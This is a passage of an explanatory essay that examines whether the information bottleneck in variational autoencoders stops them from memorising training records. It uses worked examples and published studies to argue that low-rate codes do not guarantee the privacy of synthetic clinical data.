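# Whether the information bottleneck in variational autoencoders prevents memorisation of training records, and what that means for the privacy of synthetic data

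## How a variational autoencoder is trained and used to make synthetic records

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine learning model made of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the record from that list. After training, the decoder alone can turn random numbers into new records that resemble the training records. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* and tested it on images of handwritten digits and faces.

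Much of the later interest in VAEs concerns tables of data about people. Medical data are hard to share, and an artificial table that kept the statistical patterns of the real one without including its patients' records would remove much of the difficulty. For *Generating Artificial Patients With Reliable Clinical Characteristics Using a Geometry-Based Variational Autoencoder* (2025), Ferré, Allassonnière and colleagues trained a variant of the VAE on 85 clinical features from each of 521 patients awaiting anaesthesia, and generated cohorts of 5,000 and 10,000 artificial patients.

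A VAE is designed to discard detail when it encodes a record. A common argument for the privacy of synthetic cohorts is that, because of this loss, the model never passes on the full record and so cannot memorise it. Judging this argument requires knowing what the encoder and decoder each receive during training, and which of them is used to generate the synthetic table.

### One record through the two networks

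One row of a hospital table might describe a 67-year-old woman with diabetes. Before training, software turns her row into numbers. A yes-or-no column becomes 0 or 1, a column with several categories becomes a string of zeros with a single 1 marking her category, and numerical columns are put on a common scale. In the anaesthesia study, this step expanded the 85 features into 103 columns.

The encoder receives these numbers and outputs two values for each dimension of the code, a mean μ and a spread σ (a standard deviation). Together they describe a bell curve, or Gaussian, of possible codes for this patient. The program then draws one code from it:

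z = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is fresh random noise from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder outputs μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 in some dimension, and the noise is −0.5, the code in that dimension is 1.4. The next time the same patient comes up, the noise might be 1 and the code 1.7. Kingma and Welling wrote the draw in this form because keeping the randomness separate from μ and σ lets the program calculate how a small change in either would change the final error, and adjust the encoder accordingly.

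The decoder receives no information about the patient except the code, and it outputs a probability distribution for every column. *Combining propensity score methods with variational autoencoders for generating synthetic data* (Farhadyar, Bonofiglio and colleagues, 2024) describes a version built for clinical cohorts and applied to an international stroke trial. In that version, one group of output units gives a mean and a spread for each continuous variable, and another gives a probability for each binary variable.

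The program then scores the decoder's distributions by computing how probable they make the patient's original record. If the decoder gave diabetes a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that column is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1; if it gave 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. For age, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the decoder's mean and the true value of 67, and the decoder can lower it further by narrowing its spread around 67.

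The program compares the decoder's output with the patient's original record. Training adds noise between the encoder and the decoder but not to the record used for comparison, so each correction to the decoder's weights depends on the patient's true values. Ferré and colleagues ran 1,000 passes through their 521 patients' records, so the program made this comparison about 1,000 times for each patient.

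A VAE's generator learns directly from real records, whereas the generator in its main rival, the generative adversarial network (GAN), learns only from the feedback of a second network trained to tell real records from artificial ones. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) built a model of each kind in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* and noted that VAEs "directly use data to build the generator". They considered this an advantage for producing realistic output, but thought it made formal privacy protection harder to add than in a GAN, whose generator never has access to real data during training.

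### The training objective

Reconstruction error is only half of what training minimises. For one record x, the full loss is:

loss(x) = average over the noise of [−log p(x | z)] + β × KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the reconstruction error just described, where p(x | z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original record given the code z. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for this record, and p(z) is the prior, which is the same fixed distribution for every record and usually a standard Gaussian in every dimension. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The rate is this second term averaged over all the training records. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) calls the reconstruction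 error "distortion" and describes training as minimising distortion plus β times rate.

With Gaussians the divergence has a simple formula, which Kingma and Welling derive in an appendix. Each code dimension contributes

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For the dimension above, with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, this comes to about 2.25. A dimension with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.95 contributes less than 0.01, since the encoder's bell curve almost coincides with the prior and the code drawn from it would look much the same for any patient. A code becomes informative about a record when its mean moves away from zero or its spread shrinks, and either change increases the penalty.

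These figures are in nats. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A nat is the same kind of unit but based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits, so our 2.25 nats are about 3.25 bits. Alemi and colleagues explain the rate as the extra bits needed to write down the encoder's codes with a scheme designed for the prior.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how much detail a few nats can carry. The researchers trained a simplified model to redraw a small white figure from its true position, size, shape and rotation, sent through a noisy channel. They gradually raised the permitted divergence from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the redrawn pictures got only the position right. They also got the size right by 7.3 nats, the shape by 15.4 and the rotation by 23.8, at which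 point they looked close to the originals. The order reflects how much each feature reduces reconstruction error. Drawing the figure a few pixels out of place adds more error than turning it the wrong way.

Mutual information is the quantity that the rate is meant to control. It measures how much knowing the code reduces one's uncertainty about the record, on average over all records. If code and record are independent it is zero. If the code determines the record completely, it equals the entropy of the data, i.e. all the information there is. Nobody can compute it directly in a realistic VAE, but the rate is never smaller. Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, write out the relation:

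rate = mutual information + KL( average code distribution ‖ prior )

The average code distribution comes from averaging the encoder's bell curves over all the training records. Since the last term cannot be negative, a rate of 10 nats guarantees that the code carries at most 10 nats of information about a record on average. The rate does not limit how much the decoder's weights retain.

The factor β sets how heavily the loss penalises the rate. At β = 1 the loss is that of the original VAE. As β approaches zero, the model becomes something close to an ordinary autoencoder, whose encoder can lower the loss by shrinking its spreads to almost nothing. A very large β pushes all means to 0 and all spreads to 1, so the decoder receives pure noise. This adjustable limit on information is the information bottleneck, and it does not require a short code. The tabular VAE of Xu and colleagues has a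 code of 128 numbers, yet one of their test tables, an extract of census data on adults, has only 15 columns (more once the categories are encoded as strings of zeros and ones). When the code is that large, the limit comes from the noise and the penalty on the rate.

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that, when β = 1, the negative of the loss equals the logarithm of the probability that the whole model assigns to the record, minus another KL divergence that measures the encoder's imperfection. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the negative loss is a lower bound on that log-probability, known as the "evidence lower bound", or ELBO. Training a VAE therefore raises, approximately, the probability it assigns to the particular records in its training table.

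The program picks a random batch of records, draws noise for each, computes the loss, and slightly adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it. It then repeats these steps with the next batch.

### From random codes to a synthetic table

An ordinary autoencoder is a poor source of new records. Its codes may gather in isolated clusters with large gaps between them, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, and a code from a gap decodes into nonsense. The rate term counteracts this by pulling every patient's bell curve towards the same prior, so a random draw from the prior will probably land in a region the decoder has learned to decode.

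After training, the program generates a synthetic record by drawing a code from the prior, passing it through the decoder, and drawing a value for each column from the resulting distributions. It repeats this for as many rows as the user wants. This stage uses no real patient's record and doesn't involve the encoder. Danks, in *VAEs for Synthetic Data Generation*, a report on an internship project for England's National Health Service, describes the encoder as primarily a training tool that can be discarded afterwards.

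Synthetic records can also be generated by encoding real patients and decoding the resulting noisy codes. Each synthetic patient is then based on one real patient. Farhadyar and colleagues prefer sampling from the prior on privacy grounds, because the original data can then influence the synthetic data only through the decoder's trained parameters. They are right, so anything a table generated from the prior reveals about a particular person must have come through those parameters.

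Two variants matter for health data. The first is the tabular VAE (TVAE) of Xu and colleagues, which keeps the objective at β = 1 and adapts the inputs and outputs to tables that mix numerical and categorical columns. Many numerical columns have several peaks, so the method fits a set of Gaussians to each one, then replaces each value with a label for one of the peaks and a number for the position within it. In their benchmark, classifiers trained on TVAE output did somewhat better on real test data than classifiers trained on output from their own GAN, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.52 against 0.47. Training on the real data gave 0.74. TVAE is simpler to train than a GAN, according to *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), and clinical researchers still use it, for example in *Machine learning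 models for estimating counterfactuals in a single-arm inflammatory bowel disease study* (2026).

A conditional VAE takes a label as an additional input, so the user can ask for records of a given kind. *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (Tucker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a conditional VAE that generates the activity levels of 978 genes in tumour samples, with the cancer subtype as the label. One of its two training sets contains 1,089 breast cancer patients, 40 of whom have the rarest subtype.

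### What an organisation may release

An organisation with a trained VAE can publish only the synthetic table, or it can publish the decoder so that others can generate their own records. It can also share the whole model, including the encoder, with colleagues who want to encode new patients' records or continue the training.

These releases allow very different attacks. Someone who has only the table can compare a person's record with the synthetic rows, perhaps with the help of a public reference sample. Someone with the decoder can do much more, because they can generate unlimited records and search for the code whose output is closest to the person's record. Someone with the whole model can also feed in the record and estimate both terms of the training loss.

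Privacy researchers classify attacks in a similar way. Tucker and colleagues call an attack no-box if it works from the released synthetic data, black-box if it sends queries to the model, and white-box if it exploits internal signals such as gradients or likelihoods. These categories match the three releases only approximately, because a decoder behind a web interface permits black-box attacks, while a downloadable file of its weights lets an attacker inspect that half of the model. Tucker and colleagues regard the no-box setting as the weakest for the attacker and the one that fits how institutions share synthetic genomic data. Anyone with the decoder can produce tables, so an attack that succeeds on the table also threatens the larger releases. Failed attacks on the table do not show that the decoder is safe to release.

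### Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was included can itself reveal something sensitive. For example, if a model was trained on cancer patients, anyone whose record was used had cancer. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game in which a challenger trains a model, flips a coin, and shows the attacker either a training record or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker has to say which it is. They argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure of success, because an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same accuracy, 50.05%, as a useless attack that does 0.05 percentage points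 better than guessing on everyone. They recommend reporting how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. One such measure is the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of training records an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members; random guessing scores 1%.

Differential privacy (DP) approaches the matter from the other side, with a limit on what any attack could achieve. Let M be the entire randomised procedure that leads from a training table to a release, and let D and D′ be two tables that differ only in the presence of one person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

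P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This limits membership inference. Let S be the releases that would lead an attacker to declare that a certain patient was in the data. The probability of S is the attack's false positive rate for that patient if the patient is absent, and its true positive rate if the patient is present. At ε = 1, an attack with 1% false positives can therefore reach a true positive rate of at most 2.7%, plus δ. At ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the formula rules out almost nothing, so the value of ε matters as much as the claim of differential privacy. The US standards agency NIST describes differential privacy as a relatively mature technology that still lacks standards. In March 2025 it published its final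 advice on how to assess such claims in Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025).

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of the procedure that produces the data, so nobody can establish it by inspecting a finished table. Ordinary VAE training comes with no proof that it satisfies the definition. The usual way to get that proof is to use DP training, which clips each record's effect on the gradients and adds noise to them. This somewhat reduces the quality of the synthetic data.

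## The argument that lossy encoding keeps records private

In its strongest form, the argument that a VAE protects its training records has four premises:

1. The code is too small to hold a whole record. At a rate of 10 nats, for example, it carries on average no more information than the answers to about 14 yes-or-no questions, while each patient in the anaesthesia study had 85 features.
2. So the model cannot store individual records. The decoder receives nothing about a patient except the code, and can learn only what patients with similar codes have in common.
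3. Synthetic records come from random codes, so none of them corresponds to a real person.
4. Data without copies of real records is private.

Only premises 1 and 2 depend on the bottleneck. Premises 3 and 4 alone make an argument about synthetic data in general, since a GAN also starts from random numbers. Groß and Wunder (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation via Lipschitz-Regularised Variational Autoencoders*, address this general argument by asking how a record that is not real could violate anyone's privacy. They answer that generative models are prone to memorising details of their training records and often produce synthetic data that resembles those records too closely.

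Authors usually state only one or two of the premises. Some want to share the codes of real patients, others a synthetic table or the decoder that generates it.

### Claims about sharing codes

Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) make the clearest recent claim that a VAE's latent codes protect privacy. In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, they use a VAE built on simulated access logs to flag suspicious access to patient files, such as staff opening records outside working hours. They write that the architecture "promotes privacy" because it turns raw data into latent representations that contain no immediately identifiable information. They credit the KL term with "preventing memorization of identifying patient information", and add that weighting this term more heavily, with β above 1, strengthens the protection.

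They also concede that their framework has no formal differential privacy guarantee, and that its privacy claims rest on "practical observations rather than rigorous theoretical justifications". Their main results are for anomaly detection, where the system achieved an F1 score of 0.93.

A shared code belongs to one particular patient, so premise 3 does not help here. The limit on the code's information is directly relevant to the proposal, because someone who receives a code with few bits about a patient learns little about that patient from it, on average. But the statement about memorisation is about the trained model, and the rate does not limit what the decoder's weights retain.

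### Claims about sharing synthetic data

Farhadyar and colleagues make the most careful claim about synthetic data. They write that a low-dimensional code and sampling from the prior "can decrease the risk of data leakage" if the VAE is not overfitted. A model overfits when it fits its training records much better than new records from the same population. This condition is close to the point in dispute, which is whether the bottleneck prevents the VAE from memorising training records.

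Panfilo, Boudewijn and colleagues (2023) assert premise 3 much more strongly in *A Deep Learning-Based Pipeline for the Generation of Synthetic Tabular Data*. They built a VAE pipeline for business data, and several of them worked at Aindo, a synthetic data company. They write that every synthetic record is artificial, "bearing no relation to entities in the original database". They mention that an overfitted model could replicate exact patterns and so expose people, but they call this a minor risk that is significant only in small datasets. Many clinical datasets are small, including the one in the anaesthesia study.

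That study also contains the plainest example of premise 4. Ferré and colleagues conclude that their artificial patients "could not be matched with real patients", thus "guaranteeing" confidentiality. They base this partly on the findings that more than 99.9% of the artificial records were not similar to the original data, and that the artificial records lay further from the real ones than the real ones lay from each other. They also cite an experiment in which three experienced anaesthetists tried to sort 100 patients into real and artificial. The agreement coefficients ranged from −0.12 to 0.15, where guessing would give 0. This result is good evidence that the artificial patients look plausible, but it doesn't show that they protect confidentiality, because an exact copy of a real patient would have looked just as real to the anaesthetists.

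*Mimicking clinical trials with synthetic acute myeloid leukemia patients* uses the same reasoning for two kinds of generator that are not VAEs. It lists zero exact matches among the evidence that its synthetic cohorts "prohibit re-identification".

Di Salvo, Tafler and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving datasets by capturing feature distributions with Conditional VAEs*, propose sharing either synthetic records or the decoder. Each record is a list of 768 numbers that a large vision model computes from an image, such as a breast ultrasound. They describe their VAE's synthetic records as anonymous and measure their distance from the nearest real ones. They list as a limitation that they "did not rigorously investigate formal privacy guarantees". Sharing the decoder requires stronger evidence of privacy than sharing a table of synthetic records.

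Companies that sell synthetic data software make the strongest claims. Protegrity's *Introduction* to its product lists "No 1:1 mapping between synthetic and real data" and "No re-identification risk", although a table in the same document rates that risk as "Low". The software can use a tabular VAE, but Protegrity's *Supported Models* names GANs as a primary approach, so these are not claims about the bottleneck. In a newer version of the documentation, Protegrity writes more modestly of "reducing privacy risk".

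MOSTLY AI's *Privacy-protection mechanisms* similarly claims "no 1:1 relationship with the original data", and adds that drawing records at random introduces noise that helps to preserve privacy. NVIDIA advertises "no one-to-one mapping to original records" for a product built on a language model. The phrase is accurate in the sense that no synthetic row was made by editing a corresponding real row, but it does not establish how much any synthetic row depends on a particular person's data.

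Public bodies have been more cautious. In the NHS internship report, Danks asks only as a question for further work whether differential privacy is necessary, or whether the noise already in a VAE "is enough to disguise the real data". Danks thinks a satisfactory answer would require stronger attacks than the available software offered. NHSX, the health service's digital unit, said it was reviewing VAEs "combined with differential privacy", which is different from relying on the bottleneck. *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, a guide from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, warns against premise 3 directly. It accepts that synthetic data attempts to break one-to-one mappings, but adds that the label "synthetic" does not guarantee privacy.

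### What the argument gets right

Synthetic data removes one risk of conventional anonymisation. An anonymised table still has one row per patient, so someone who recognises a few details can find the patient's row and read the rest. A table generated from the prior has no rows made by editing individual patients' records.

VAE output is also often smoother than the real data, because the decoder averages over records with similar codes. If the encoder gives a 60-year-old and a 70-year-old almost the same distribution of codes, a code from that region could have come from either of them, and the decoder minimises its expected squared error by outputting a mean age of 65. Farhadyar and colleagues note that VAEs have trouble with variables whose distribution is skewed or has two peaks, so they transform such variables into something closer to a single symmetric peak before training and reverse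 the transformation afterwards. Di Salvo and colleagues found a related effect. When they drew codes from a narrower distribution than the prior, the resulting vectors lay closer to the typical example of each class.

This smoothing tends to distort the records of unusual patients the most. The UK Statistics Authority's *Synthetic Data and Ethics* says that synthetic data "cannot be an exact copy" of real data and may lack some of its outliers. The authority means this as a warning about quality, since outliers "often tell a very important story", not as a guarantee of privacy.

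Exact copies can be rare. In *Synthetic electronic health records generated with variational graph autoencoders* (2023), Nikolentzos, Vazirgiannis and colleagues trained a VAE on the hospital timelines of 6,535 patients with an irregular heart rhythm, after dropping every diagnosis and medication that occurred fewer than 50 times. They then generated 10,000 artificial timelines and compared each one with its closest match in the training data, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most scores were around 0.55. A small fraction were close to 1, and the researchers say that anyone releasing the data must remove these near-identical replicas. In larger batches of 20,000, more than 99% of the timelines were novel, but each batch could still contain nearly 200 replicas. Adding enough noise inside the decoder eliminated the replicas.

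The best theoretical support for the argument is conditional. In *A Cautionary Reflection on (Pseudo-)Synthetic Data from Deep Learning on Personal Data*, Ricciato (2024) worries that a generator could learn a hidden rule for disguising its training records. It might, for instance, place each synthetic point at a fixed distance from a real one along a curve. No synthetic record would then look like a real one, but anyone who guessed the rule could recover the originals. Ricciato accepts that a bottleneck can rule this out if the model's capacity is far smaller than the size of the data, but says he does not know how to measure that size for this purpose.

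A small code does not satisfy this condition by itself. Di Salvo and colleagues use a code of 100 numbers, but the layer sizes they report imply a decoder with about 220,000 weights. Their breast ultrasound training set contains only about 420,000 numbers (546 images with 768 numbers each).

### Five things "memorise" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "memorise". Someone who says that a VAE cannot memorise may mean any of five things, and evidence about one can be nearly worthless for judging another.

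The narrowest meaning of memorisation is exact reproduction, where a synthetic row matches a training row in every column. In a table containing only sex and blood group, this happens constantly by chance and reveals nothing. It hardly ever happens with continuous measurements because the program draws each value from a bell curve, so a model that had stored a patient's blood pressure of 141.3 might output 141.2 or 141.5.

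Near-copies differ slightly from the original records, so counting them requires a measure of distance and a cut-off. Nikolentzos and colleagues, for example, discarded timelines with a similarity above 0.9 before they assessed realism. An invented example in Protegrity's documentation shows why the distinction between exact copies and near-copies matters. The original table has four people: a 42-year-old with a dog, a 25-year-old with a cat, an 18-year-old with a dog and a 53-year-old with a hamster. The first four synthetic people are 48 with a dog, 21 with a cat, 19 with a dog and 51 with a hamster. All the names are new and no row is an exact copy, but each of these rows has the same pet as one of the originals and an age that differs by one to six years.

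A third meaning is dependence on one record, or how much the model would differ if that record had been missing. The memorisation score measures this by comparing the probability the model gives a record after training with it and after training without it. Suppose a model gives a patient's record a probability of one in a million after training on everyone, and one in fifty million after training on everyone except that patient. Including the record made it fifty times more likely, so the model clearly depends on it. Even so, an organisation would have to generate about a hundred tables of 10,000 rows each before it could expect to see the record once.

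Membership is detectable if an outsider can tell from the released table whether a record was in the training data. A model may depend on a record without anyone being able to detect it from the table. Membership can't be detected without such dependence, because if the release would be equally likely with or without a certain patient's record, no attack can do better than guessing whether that patient was included.

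Finally, an attacker who knows some facts about a person may use the synthetic data to infer a hidden attribute, such as a diagnosis. Danks tested for this with a table of 8,873 seriously ill patients, training predictors on synthetic versions of the table and using them to predict the real patients' ages. On two of three tests, the VAE's data protected age about as well as data with unrelated columns. But stricter differential privacy did not reliably improve the scores, so Danks suspected that the tests were not measuring privacy properly. Inference can also succeed without memorisation. If a synthetic table correctly shows that smokers have more lung disease, it helps an attacker guess the health of any smoker, including those who were never in the data. Successful inference points to memorisation only when it works better for people in the training data than for similar people outside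 it.

An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. An addiction clinic trains a VAE on its patients' records and publishes a synthetic table. Four rows represent each table.

| Table | Age | Occupation | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 58 | Lighthouse keeper | Alcohol |
| Training | 34 | Teacher | Opioids |
| Training | 41 | Driver | Alcohol |
| Training | 29 | Nurse | Cannabis |
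| Synthetic | 37 | Teacher | Alcohol |
| Synthetic | 44 | Driver | Opioids |
| Synthetic | 31 | Lighthouse keeper | Cannabis |
| Synthetic | 52 | Nurse | Alcohol |

No training row is reproduced exactly, since every synthetic row differs from every training row in at least two of the three columns. But software usually takes its list of possible occupations from the training table, so "lighthouse keeper" can appear in the output only if a real patient had that job. Anyone who sees it there and knows that the area has just one lighthouse keeper can tell that this person attended an addiction clinic. They cannot tell which substance was involved, because the synthetic row would list the wrong one.

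The example also violates differential privacy. The probability that a table contains the lighthouse keeper's occupation is positive with their record and zero without it, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. A tighter bottleneck would not prevent the leak either, because the decoder could learn how common each occupation is even if the codes carried no information.

MOSTLY AI guards against this kind of leak by replacing rare categories with a placeholder before training. Its documentation gives the job title "President of the United States" as an example, and treats "the mere knowledge that a customer was part of the original dataset" as a breach of privacy. The placeholder would have protected the lighthouse keeper. It does less for someone whose values are each common but unique in combination, such as a 29-year-old widowed dentist with four children.

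## What the bottleneck limits and what it leaves free

Premise 1 is true of the code, since ten nats cannot describe a patient with 85 features. But it does not follow, as Premise 2 claims, that the model cannot store the patient's record. If the decoder already holds the record in its weights, the code needs only enough information to pick it out from the others. Similarly, a five-digit patient number is enough to retrieve hundreds of pages from a hospital archive because the pages are already stored there.

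Whether a VAE can work like such an archive depends on what the rate restricts and on what a good decoder does with the code.

### The two parts of the rate

The rate is an average over two random choices. Pick one of the N training records at random, call it x, and draw a code z from the encoder's bell curve for it. The rate is the average of

ln [ q(z | x) / p(z) ]

where p(z) is the prior. Now let q(z) be the average code distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) splits the logarithm in two:

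ln [ q(z | x) / p(z) ] = ln [ q(z | x) / q(z) ] + ln [ q(z) / p(z) ]

The average of ln [ q(z | x) / q(z) ] is the mutual information between record and code. It compares how likely the code is for this record with how likely it is for the training records in general. The remaining term does not contain x, so its average depends only on how often each code occurs overall, and equals the KL divergence between the average code distribution and the prior. Together they give the relation from the first section:

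rate = mutual information + KL( average code distribution ‖ prior )

Only the mutual information measures how much the codes reveal about individual records. The KL divergence measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from the prior. It grows when the codes leave gaps in the region the prior covers or cluster where the prior has low density, so a model can have a high rate even if its codes carry little information about any one record.

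The mutual information also cannot exceed ln N nats, or log₂ N bits, for N equally likely training records, however long the records are. This is because the only uncertainty a code can resolve is which of the N records went into the encoder. When Bozkurt and colleagues lowered β below 1 in their trained models, the mutual information stopped rising at this limit, while the mismatch with the prior kept growing.

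Both terms depend only on the encoder's bell curves and the prior, not on the decoder. Two VAEs with the same encoder and prior therefore have the same rate, even if one decoder has learned nothing and the other can reproduce the training table.

### How few bits single out a record

The 521 patients in the anaesthesia study need only 9 bits, or 6.3 nats, to tell them apart. The 10 nats in premise 1 are therefore more than enough to name any one of them. Here are the figures for other tables mentioned so far, and for two larger groups:

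| Group | Number of records | Bits needed to single out one |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia patients | 521 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer patients | 1,089 | 10.1 |
| Patients with an irregular heart rhythm | 6,535 | 12.7 |
| A large national register | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Everyone alive | about 8 billion | 33 |

Doubling the table adds one bit. Adding columns adds none, although it makes each record more revealing.

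Useful models often have rates above these figures. Burgess and colleagues had to permit 15.4 nats, or 22 bits, before their model reproduced shapes correctly, and 22 bits are enough to give more than four million records a distinct number. The 23.8 nats needed for rotation are enough to do the same for every living person. Part of these rates may reflect the mismatch with the prior rather than information about the record, but rates this high do not prevent a code from identifying a record.

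The records must then be stored in the decoder's weights, which usually have enough room. A table of 4,096 records of 200 bits each takes up about 820,000 bits. A decoder with 220,000 weights, the number implied by Di Salvo and colleagues' layer sizes, takes up about 7 million bits at 32 bits per weight. Training cannot use all of that space efficiently, so this comparison shows only that lack of room is not an obstacle.

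### What the best possible decoder outputs

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, worked out what a decoder of unlimited capacity would learn from a fixed encoder. For any code z, its best output is a weighted average of the training records:

output(z) = w₁(z) × x₁ + w₂(z) × x₂ + … + w_N(z) × x_N

wₙ(z) = q(z | xₙ) / [ q(z | x₁) + q(z | x₂) + … + q(z | x_N) ]

The weight wₙ(z) is the probability that the code z came from record n, given that each record was equally likely to be encoded. During training, z occurs with record n in proportion to q(z | xₙ), but the decoder must give the same output for z whichever record produced it. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the records, weighted by how often each occurs with z.

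The codes of the 60-year-old and the 70-year-old overlap. If a code is nine times as likely to have come from the younger patient, the decoder outputs an age of 61 instead of 65, and if it almost certainly came from the younger patient, the decoder outputs 60. For a yes-or-no column such as diabetes, the decoder's probability is the share of patients who have the disease, weighted by how likely each patient is to have produced the code.

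The result also applies to decoders that output their own spread for a numerical column. The best spread is then the weighted standard deviation of the training values, which shrinks to zero as the weight concentrates on one record. A value sampled from such a narrow distribution almost exactly matches the patient's true value, so random sampling in the final step of generation does not protect the patient in this case.

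β does not appear in the formula. It multiplies the KL term, which does not involve the decoder, so β can affect the output only by changing the encoder's bell curves. When the curves are narrow and far apart, one weight is close to 1 and the decoder returns a stored record. When they overlap heavily, many records share the weight. Shu and colleagues note that as the encoder becomes smoother, i.e. gives more similar codes to different records, every weight should move towards 1/N and the output towards the average of the whole table. They proposed smoothing the encoder deliberately as a cure for overfitting, on top of the usual KL term.

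### A table of 4,096 records

The size of the code can be a misleading guide to how much a model has memorised. Suppose a table describes 4,096 people with 200 yes-or-no fields each, all filled in by tossing coins. No entry predicts any other, so a model that outputs someone's 200 fields correctly must have stored them. Each record contains 200 bits, but the code needs only 12 bits to pick out one of the 4,096 records.

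Suppose the VAE's code has four dimensions and the encoder places the records on a regular grid. Each dimension has 8 positions, from −1.75 to 1.75 in steps of 0.5. This gives 8⁴ = 4,096 grid points, so each record has its own. The encoder uses the same spread σ for every record and dimension.

The formula for the KL penalty from the first section gives the rate. The average of μ² over the eight positions is 1.3125. With σ = 0.02, each dimension contributes

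½ × (1.3125 + 0.0004 − 1 + 7.824) ≈ 4.07 nats

and the four dimensions together contribute 16.3 nats, or 23.5 bits. By the standard of premise 1, this is a tight bottleneck, since the code could hold less than an eighth of a record. But neighbouring grid points are 25 spreads apart, so the bell curves do not overlap and every training code identifies its record. The mutual information is at its ceiling of 12 bits. The other 11.5 bits of the rate are the mismatch between 4,096 tiny islands of codes and a smooth prior.

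To generate a synthetic record, the program draws a random code from the prior and the decoder applies the weights. In about 95% of draws, one training record has more than 99% of the weight, so the decoder reproduces each of that record's 200 fields correctly with a probability of at least 99%. The exceptions are codes that fall almost exactly halfway between two grid points in some dimension. The synthetic table would consist mostly of real people's records.

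At β = 1, training would favour this outcome. The loss is about 23.5 bits per record, all of it rate, because the reconstructions are practically perfect. If the encoder instead gave every record the same code distribution, the rate would be zero, but the decoder would have to guess 200 coin tosses, which would make the loss 200 bits. Memorising gives the lower loss up to a β of about 8.5. Real tables have patterns that a model can learn without storing individual records, so memorisation reduces the loss by less there, and the reduction is largest for records that fit the patterns badly.

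The example has a weakness. With such narrow spreads, only about 2% of random codes lie within five spreads of a grid point in all four dimensions. Training would practically never show the decoder the rest of the space, and a real network might do something else there than the formula prescribes. Widening the spread to 0.1 removes this difficulty, because a grid point is then only 2.5 spreads from the midpoint to its neighbour and the training codes reach into the gaps. A random code still gives its most likely record 81% of the weight on average:

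| Encoder spread | Rate | Average weight of the most likely record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 23.5 bits | 99% |
| 0.1 | 14.2 bits | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 bits | 3% |

In principle, complete memorisation is possible at exactly 12 bits. The encoder would have to divide the prior into 4,096 regions of equal probability, one for each record, and draw each record's codes from the prior within its region. The mismatch between the codes and the prior would then be zero, and every random code would decode to a single training record. An ordinary VAE needs somewhat more than 12 bits because its Gaussian distributions cannot form such regions.

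Trained models can come close to this. Bozkurt and colleagues trained a VAE on 100 images of handwritten digits. Across about 96% of the code region they plotted, one image had more than 99% of the weight, and the decoder's output was close to that image.

### A rate below log₂ N

With a spread of 0.5, the rate falls to 5.6 bits, and the bottleneck works as its defenders claim. A code can carry at most 5.6 of the 12 bits needed to single out a record. On average, at least 6.4 bits of uncertainty remain about which training record produced a given code, equivalent to a choice among more than 80 equally likely people. In the middle of the grid, the most likely record has only about 2% of the weight. Each field's probability therefore blends many people's values, and if the decoder draws each field separately, the resulting row will hardly ever match anyone.

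This suggests a much better version of the argument, in which the VAE cannot reproduce its training records as long as its rate is below log₂ N. This version compares the code with the right quantity, the number of bits needed to identify one of N records, but its condition is far harder to meet. The anaesthesia study would need a rate below 9 bits for 85 features, and smaller tables, where memorisation is most worrying, would need even lower rates.

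But the comparison with log₂ N uses an average over all records, so a few records can use far more bits than average. Suppose that 4,095 records are blended at 5.6 bits each and one unusual person's record uses 13. The average rises by less than two thousandths of a bit, too little to notice in a training log. If this record's codes all fall in a region of their own, the prior must give that region a probability of at least 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192, because a smaller probability would require a KL divergence of more than 13 bits. A synthetic table of 10,000 rows would then be expected to contain this person's record at least once.

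The training loss even encourages such exceptions. Blending distorts unusual patients' records the most, which adds to their reconstruction error. In the coin-toss table, giving one person a separate region adds 7.4 bits to the rate but can cut reconstruction error by nearly 200 bits. The reduction would be much smaller for a patient whose record resembles many others. Storing a record therefore lowers the loss most for the people whom smoothing seems to hide best. Guarantees based on noisy codes have to limit what the code reveals about every record, not just the average.

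### Memorising with an empty code

The repaired argument also assumes that a decoder must blend records together when the code carries little information. This holds for the usual tabular decoder, which draws each column separately given the code. If the code carries no information, this decoder can only reproduce how common each value is in each column. It can still reveal a rare value, such as the occupation of the only lighthouse keeper in the data, but it can reproduce a whole row only by chance.

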